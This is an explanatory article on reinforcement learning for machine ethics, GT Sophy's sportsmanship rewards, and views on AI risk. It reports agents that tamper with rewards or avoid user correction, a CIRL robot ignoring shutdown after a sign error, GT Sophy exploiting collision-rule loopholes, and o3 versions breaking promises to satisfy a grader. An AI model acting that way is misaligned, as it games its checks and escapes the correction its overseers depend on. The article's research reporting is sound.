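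| Policy in a fire | Published values | Object always arrives by the short route | Object arrives only if the robot survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, person prefers object | 6.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Short route, person prefers robot | −11 | −4 | −11 |
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Ask, then take the better route, at even odds | 5.6 | 5.35 | 4.7 |

If the object always arrives, asking wins at even odds, as Abel and colleagues concluded. If it arrives only when the robot survives, the long route is better whatever the person prefers, so the answer can't change the decision and the robot should never pay for it. (The last column doesn't count an object lost along with the robot as destroyed, which would make the short route even worse.)

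These errors undermine the example but not the general argument. A correct POMDP solver would handle any of the three columns, and would skip the question when it wasn't worth asking. But the errors show how much depends on numbers that a designer picks by hand. Abel and colleagues present it as a safeguard that the agent considers the harm it might do while learning, so it would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong. That works only if the agent already thinks the experiments are likely enough to be very bad. If it gave a 1% chance to a harm of 100, it would count the expected harm as just 1.

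### Would the agent tamper with its reward?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against building an ethical agent with RL, on the grounds that a clever enough agent would seize control of its reward signal and set it to the maximum. Abel and colleagues reply that this objection applies only to an agent that doesn't know its reward function and tries to maximise the rewards it observes. An agent that knows the function can use it to score the outcomes it predicts. That agent would gain nothing by rewiring the signal, because a future in which the object burns would still get a low score.

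This reply is consistent with the rest of the paper, in which the agent doesn't know the true utility function, because the agent does know what every outcome would be worth under each possible utility function. It only has to learn which function is true, and in both test problems it learns this from answers instead of from rewards.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later made the distinction more precise. In the paper's example, a robot should collect diamonds, but its program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the robot visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. The robot can also change the reward settings itself. A standard RL agent changes them so that both diamonds and rocks give reward, then collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no incentive to inflate its reward, but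 if it plans ahead, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Knowing the reward function therefore solves Bostrom's problem, but the agent may protect a faulty function from correction.

The 2016 design resembles a third kind of agent, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning. This kind of agent treats what the user provides as evidence about the intended reward, so it visits the user before collecting diamonds. Under certain assumptions, its only reason to influence that evidence is to make it more informative. Even this could be dangerous, since an agent might forcefully interrogate someone to learn their preferences faster.

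A POMDP does not by itself prevent tampering. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a negative result about simple reward maximisers in POMDPs that include a shutdown action and a tampering action. Tampering replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. The tampered rewards count towards the agent's goal here, but would not in the 2016 design. The safeguard is the choice of what to maximise, which a programmer could get wrong.

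Daniel Dewey had objected more broadly in 2011 that RL agents pursue numerical rewards, which is not how people treat their goals, so designers need some way to make the rewards match those goals. Abel and colleagues agree that this is an open problem, but don't think it is insurmountable. They propose using a POMDP to balance acting with learning about the right values, though the agent can only choose among the values its designers included as possibilities.

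### Wrong beliefs and conflicting answers

In both test problems, the answers are always true. If the companion in Cake or Death were instead right with probability q, an agent that heard "cake" would value baking at q and killing at 3(1 − q), so it would bake only if q were above 0.75. With a less reliable companion, the agent would kill regardless of the answer. It would do the same with a perfectly reliable companion if its designer had mistakenly set q to 0.7.

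The agent can't discover this mistake from its rewards because it never observes the true ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer must specify how people's signals relate to their values, and that the agent's conclusions depend heavily on that choice and on the agent's prior beliefs.

The same weakness affects cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proposed in 2016. A CIRL agent is uncertain about its reward function too, and learns about it from a person who knows it. In the examples of Abel and colleagues, the person is part of the environment and answers when asked, whereas CIRL treats the person as a second participant who may teach actively. CIRL can therefore represent someone who chooses an action because of what the robot will learn from it.

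Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent uncertain about its goal can have a reason to accept being switched off, because the instruction is evidence of what the person wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a programming error can remove that reason. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In a tenth of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action and ignores an instruction to shut down. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the expected result, enough to make it negative whatever instructions the person gives.

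If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the person can get an average of 0.9, as long as the robot can't bypass the button. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent responds properly to shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the person has observed. Uncertainty about values is therefore useful alongside a reliable off switch but is a poor replacement for one.

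People also disagree about what they value. Abel and colleagues suggest that one person could teach the agent and take responsibility for it, or that the agent could learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them. They don't choose between these options, but the choice affects whether the agent can manipulate its own learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can control which goal it adopts by choosing which parent to ask.

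Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can't control. The 2016 design meets this standard if there is one fact for the answers to reveal. When two users want different things, the designer has to create such a fact by deciding in advance how to combine their wishes.

### Can one utility function express ethics?

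Combining different views of ethics in a single utility function requires a common scale. In Cake or Death, killing ranks above baking only because the best outcome scores 3 under one view and 1 under the other, and nothing in either view justifies comparing those numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) addresses this problem for an agent that divides its confidence among several moral theories, each with its own reward function. A simple weighted sum of the rewards would give extra influence to any theory that used larger numbers.

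One of Ecoffet and Lehman's solutions is variance voting. For each theory, the agent subtracts the average value of its options and divides by how widely the values typically vary. It then weights the results by its confidence in each theory. If baking and killing are the only options, the better action under each theory scores +1 and the other −1, so when the agent is equally confident in both theories, the actions tie and killing three people no longer comes out ahead. Another method, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal voting budget to spend over time, but it can rule out a sensible compromise that is no theory's first choice. In both methods, the designer fixes the agent's confidence in each theory, so the agent doesn't learn which is right, whereas learning is the main purpose of the 2016 proposal.

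Some duties may not be suited to being weighed against other goals. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, argue that combining a task and an ethical theory in one objective produces unpredictable trade-offs. In their method, the agent finds the policy with the highest task value among those that satisfy a separate moral constraint. It therefore avoids a forbidden state no matter how much reward it could reach by passing through it. In their user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer errors with this method than when they modified the decision model directly.

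A designer could add such constraints to a POMDP and let the agent learn everything else. But the designer would have to write the constraints in advance, and they could fail to cover new cases, which was Abel and colleagues' objection to rules. Whether to add them depends on which mistake is worse, having a rule that doesn't cover a situation or letting the agent reason its way into breaking a rule.

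Knoks and Slavkovik say that the 2016 paper, unlike many RL proposals, has an explicit ethical utility function, so it makes sense to call the agent's actions morally better or worse. They object that the agent acts morally only incidentally, since it chooses the policy that maximises expected reward. This objection is weak for Cake or Death, where the only reward is the moral one, but stronger for Burning Room, where the rewards also include fast delivery and the penalty for asking a question. They also argue that moral reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, which a single number can't distinguish. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes one alternative, a planner that tracks several moral considerations separately.

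### Later use, and the limits of computation

Later researchers have adopted RL for machine ethics more than the POMDP itself. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a 2024 review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, lists two papers under POMDPs, compared with 13 under multi-objective RL, which handles several goals at once, and seven under inverse RL and its variants. The review found that few teams shared test problems and that most compared their systems with agents that had no ethical component, so it is hard to say whether a hidden utility function works better than the alternatives.

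Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, cite the 2016 paper as an example of programmers setting ethical rewards by intuition. They ask why a medical drone's penalty for a one-minute delay should be 10 rather than 50. They propose taking the numbers from models that experts already use, such as equations for wildlife populations. In their simulated drone tasks, these rewards gave more consistent results than hand-set ones, although the same team wrote both. Burning Room supports their complaint, since small changes to its numbers alter whether the robot should ask. But a wildlife model only predicts what will happen to the animals, and someone still has to decide how much that matters.

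The best action in a POMDP is also hard to compute because it can depend on everything the agent has observed. With three possible observations per step, there are about 3.5 billion histories after 20 steps. Abel and colleagues cite proofs that finding the best policy is intractable for a fixed number of steps and uncomputable for an unlimited number. They call for approximate methods with a guaranteed limit on error, but even a small error in value can allow a serious ethical mistake. In Cake or Death, killing at once is only 0.5 worse than asking first, so a method accurate to within 0.5 could choose it.

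Abel and colleagues also thought that limits of this kind should inform debate about the singularity, the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence. They complained that most discussion was abstract and that vague language could hide its assumptions. They suggested using RL to define the idea formally and work out what would have to be true about computational difficulty and philosophy for a singularity to happen physically. They said they were already working on such an analysis.

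## Work at Sony AI: sportsmanship in racing, and public views on AI risk

Unlike the agent in the 2016 paper, which could ask people what they valued, the racing agent Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) had only the reward that its designers wrote. Sony AI built it to beat the best human players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation racing game, without driving unfairly. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) lists MacGlashan among the six of its 27 authors who led the research and development.

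Speed was fairly easy to reward. The agent chose how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake ten times a second. It earned reward for progress along the track and lost some for leaving the track, hitting a wall or skidding. Within a day or two of training, it was faster than 95% of the human players in the team's data. But an agent rewarded only for progress could do well by following a fast car and never risking a pass. The team added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. Because the two cancel out, the agent can't gain reward overall by dropping back and overtaking again, a reward cycle like those that human praise can create.

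### Why etiquette is hard to reward

Human judges called stewards review incidents in a race and decide who deserves a penalty. They tolerate a little accidental contact and consider the context, including how the contact affected the cars. If a driver brakes slightly earlier than expected and the car behind hits them, the stewards may blame the driver behind. GT Sophy received information from the game about whether it had touched another car, but not about who was at fault.

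Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), which MacGlashan wrote with Patrick MacAlpine and Alisa Devlic, describes how the team began by penalising every collision, whoever caused it. This sometimes made the agent timid, and it braked near opponents or gave way to them. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained another agent with very large penalties. That agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

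The team next tried to penalise only collisions that the agent had caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a classifier to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, using the limited data and conversations with stewards. With every version, the agent found a loophole that let it hit opponents without a penalty. Just over a week before its first public event, in July 2021, it raced against skilled players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. It pushed cars out of the way and blocked them so aggressively that the testers said it would be thrown out of a real event.

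In the final week, the team switched to a reward with three collision penalties, which add up when more than one applies:

| Penalty | When it applies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | The agent touches another car, whoever is at fault | Fixed |
| Rear-end | The agent hits a car in front | Grows with the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision (Sarthe track only) | The agent rear-ends a car or sideswipes it on a straight, or collides in a bend without having been hit from behind | Fixed |

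The small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, because every collision was now penalized. The other two penalties discouraged the worst driving without making the agent avoid every nearby car. For instance, the rear-end penalty is four times as large at a speed difference of 20 km/h as at 10 km/h.

The first of these penalties resembles the one that had made early agents timid. According to the post, it no longer had that effect because the agent had become better at driving near other cars and had trained against better opponents. Suppose an attempt to pass earns 3 points on average before collisions are counted, and contact loses 10. A driver who makes contact in 40% of attempts loses an average of 4 points to collisions, more than the 3 gained, and should stay behind. A better driver who makes contact in only 10% of attempts loses an average of 1 point and should try to pass.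 The agent improved partly because it had better information. An early version measured only the distance to other cars, whereas the final one also received their velocity and acceleration.

When Wurman and colleagues removed some of the penalties, the agents became noticeably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. But the final reward did not solve the problem of assigning blame, since an agent lost reward even when another driver ran into it. To choose among the trained agents, a committee reviewed scores, plots and videos, then sent the best candidates to race against test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final choice.

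### Practice opponents and the 2021 races

An agent's sportsmanship also depended on which opponents it trained against. Training only against copies of itself did not prepare it for human drivers, who are less precise and may brake early for a corner. The team compared three groups of training opponents, training five agents from scratch with each group. They then raced teams of four copies of each agent against four copies of the October 2021 version of GT Sophy on the Sarthe track.

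Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions and had middling scores. Those trained against aggressive, accident-prone agents learned to keep away from other cars, which made them uncompetitive. A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents produced the best results in both points and collisions. This comparison probably favours the mixture somewhat, because the October agent had trained with the same mixture and may have driven much like the opponents in it. The collision count was also only a rough guide to which contacts stewards might have penalised.

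In the July event, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best players on three tracks. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022), which MacGlashan also co-wrote, describes how GT Sophy lost. It won the first two races and led 40–38. The last race, at Sarthe, counted double, and the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh to win 86–70 overall.

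The team traced the defeat to three faults. One car spun when it switched mid-bend from its policy for driving alone to its policy for traffic. The cars also drove too slowly when an opponent was some way ahead, a situation they had rarely met in training. They had come to rely on a signal that a car was within 75 metres, although they also received its exact distance and speed. The third fault came on the last lap, when one car overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka but braked when he attacked again. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once they were behind, so it had little practice at defending a position. The team blamed the last two faults on gaps in training, not on the collision penalties, although they look like the timidity of the early agents.

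The team replaced the two policies with one, added the missing situations to training and built stronger opponents. In the October rematch, with the same tracks, cars and drivers, GT Sophy took the top two places in every race and won 104–52. At Sarthe, they used a separate policy for the crowded first 2,100 metres. The leading GT Sophy car still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but recovered to win.

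By October the agents were much faster in traffic, but less clearly cleaner. In July they received two collision infractions and a warning, while the humans received one infraction. In the October race at Sarthe alone, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The totals of four penalties and two are too small to show a real difference between them and the humans. Sony AI's 2026 retrospective quoted Peter Wurman, who managed the project, as calling GT Sophy "the first real AI that we could call a good sport". GT Sophy is now a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7 and can drive more than 500 cars.

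### Finding the part of a reward that causes trouble

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep a separate value estimate for each part of an agent's reward. This helps a designer work out why an agent brakes beside an opponent. A single overall estimate doesn't show whether the agent expects a collision or has misjudged how much it would gain by staying alongside.

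Suppose an agent expects these future rewards from two actions:

| Action | Progress | Passing | Collisions | Total Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay alongside | 8 | 3 | −9 | 2 |
| Brake | 5 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The agent brakes because 3 is more than 2, and the separate columns show that the difference comes from the expected collision penalty. The prediction is wrong if collisions are rare in that situation, but if they are common, the agent may need more practice or a smaller penalty.

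The method works whenever the reward is a weighted sum of parts, R = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a),

where Qᵢ is the future reward expected from part i under the agent's current policy. The neural network produces one output for each part instead of a single total, and the agent still chooses actions using the total.

MacGlashan and colleagues also measure each part's influence on a decision. They calculate how a small change in the action would alter the total Q, then repeat the calculation without part i:

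Iᵢ = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖.

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total without part i, and λ is a step size. Since the total is the sum of its parts, the difference is the slope of wᵢQᵢ. So a part that contributes 100 whatever the agent does has no influence, while a small part can have a large influence if it changes sharply with the action.

They tried the method on standard simulated control problems rather than on racing. In one, a two-legged robot has to walk over obstacles, earning reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had far more influence than the reward for progress, and the robot often stood still. Reducing the penalty's weight to near zero at the start and then restoring it made the robot move forward sooner. This is much like the timid racing agent, which avoided collisions by avoiding other cars. (The constants printed in the appendix would restore almost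 the full weight within 10,000 training steps, not the million that the text gives, so anyone repeating the experiment should check them.)

In a second case, the agent's observations lacked information it needed. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to touch down gently, but the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward. The agent's observations did not change during the wait, so it could not predict how soon the reward would come, and its separate estimate of the landing reward stayed flat when it should have risen. When the observations included how long the craft had been still, the typical prediction error over the last 25 steps fell from 5.61 to 1.05. The problem would have been much harder to find with a single estimate of the total reward, because the estimates for the other parts were mostly correct.

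The extra estimates made learning harder at first. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm on which GT Sophy's was based. SAC trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. Suppose one network predicts 10 for progress and −6 for collisions, while the other predicts 8 and −3. The totals are 4 and 5. Taking the lower figure for each part would give 8 − 6 = 2, lower than either total. The improved version takes all its estimates from the network with the lower total, here 4.

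It also uses a method called CAGrad, which keeps a large error in one part from dominating the training. With both changes, the algorithm slightly outperformed ordinary SAC across eight test problems, whereas the simple version did significantly worse. But it trained more slowly, completing 26 training steps a second on the obstacle-walking task, compared with 174 for SAC.

Separate estimates can show which part of a reward drives a decision, but not whether the reward is right. If a rule failed to penalise a deliberate shove, an accurate collision estimate would be zero, and a designer would have to watch the car to notice the loophole. The estimates also apply only to the current policy, so they don't predict what the agent will learn to do after someone changes the weights.

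### Letting a language model write the reward

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the work that had taken the GT Sophy team years. MacGlashan is not an author. A person described the goal as winning races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. GPT-4o wrote ten possible reward functions as program code, and the system trained an agent on each of five. GPT-4.1 compared the agents in pairs, using driving data and video, and picked the best. An author then described what was wrong with that agent, and GPT-4o used the comments to write new reward functions. After four rounds, the team trained a final agent for longer.

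They repeated the process ten times. All ten final agents stayed within set limits for time in contact with other cars and time off the track, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model supplied the comments instead of a person, only three agents stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. When comparing two agents, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts 74% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (79%). People were apparently more useful for saying what to change. Both models are now old, and newer ones might need less help.

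Ma and colleagues set the limits at the worst figures from five GT Sophy agents and did not try to decide who caused a collision, so the limits do not measure sportsmanship as a steward would. They also tested the agents on one track, in one car, against the game's built-in drivers. The experiment still shows that a language model can replace much of the trial and error in writing a reward.

### Public views on reinforcement learning and AI risk

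MacGlashan has defended RL in public during years when language models received most of the attention. In November 2024 he launched Decisions & Dragons, a website that answers technical questions about the field. In August 2025 he added an answer explaining why researchers should not abandon RL. His reason, as he put it on the social network Bluesky, was that "RL is a problem, not an approach". On this view, any method that learns to act well from the results of its actions is a way of solving the RL problem, so the failure of one algorithm is no reason to give up on the field.

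That definition makes the question easy to answer, but it leaves open whether today's algorithms work well. MacGlashan has criticized them openly, telling Sony AI in August 2025, "They diverge. That's not okay." He meant that training can become unstable and fail.

MacGlashan writes on his Bluesky profile that AI "should learn from its experiences, not copy your data". In December 2024 he urged researchers to stop trying to solve AI "solely by fitting curated datasets", and accepted that the alternative was harder and would take longer. GT Sophy is his best example. The team wanted to beat the best drivers, and he told Sony AI that copying average drivers would not have achieved this. His criticism is dated as a description of language models, because developers now follow training on text with large amounts of RL, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the results.

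He also objects to how people talk about AI. In a post of 11 December 2024, he criticised a comment that treated AI as an "independent entity that some day wakes up", writing, "We know what we built and we chose to build it." The 2016 paper on ethical decisions had also criticised vague language in debates about the singularity.

Others who have worked on learning from human feedback are far more worried. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

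Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested part of this concern in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the two goals match, so the researchers made them conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Each model then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

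| Stage of o3's RL training | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes changed the early model's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late model's by 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on programming style. Their response to disagreements between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

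These results weaken the claim that engineers know what they built. OpenAI chose the training tasks and the grader, but it took an experiment to find out how far the model had learned to follow the grader instead of its developers. Similarly, on a smaller scale, GT Sophy found loopholes in rules that MacGlashan's team had written. His post is more convincing as a statement about responsibility, since people chose to build both systems and can change how they train them.

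The 2016 paper's reply to Bostrom about reward tampering doesn't cover such models either. It depends on the agent knowing its reward function, but a language model in training usually receives scores without the function that produces them.

Christiano's forecast goes much further than this evidence. The models in the experiment had no safety training, and the researchers had deliberately given them false beliefs about the grader. The models broke promises to finish coding tasks but did not try to seize control of anything. Højmark and colleagues do expect reward-seeking to increase as developers use more RL, and warn that it may be hard to train away. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score as well as one that shares its developers' aims.
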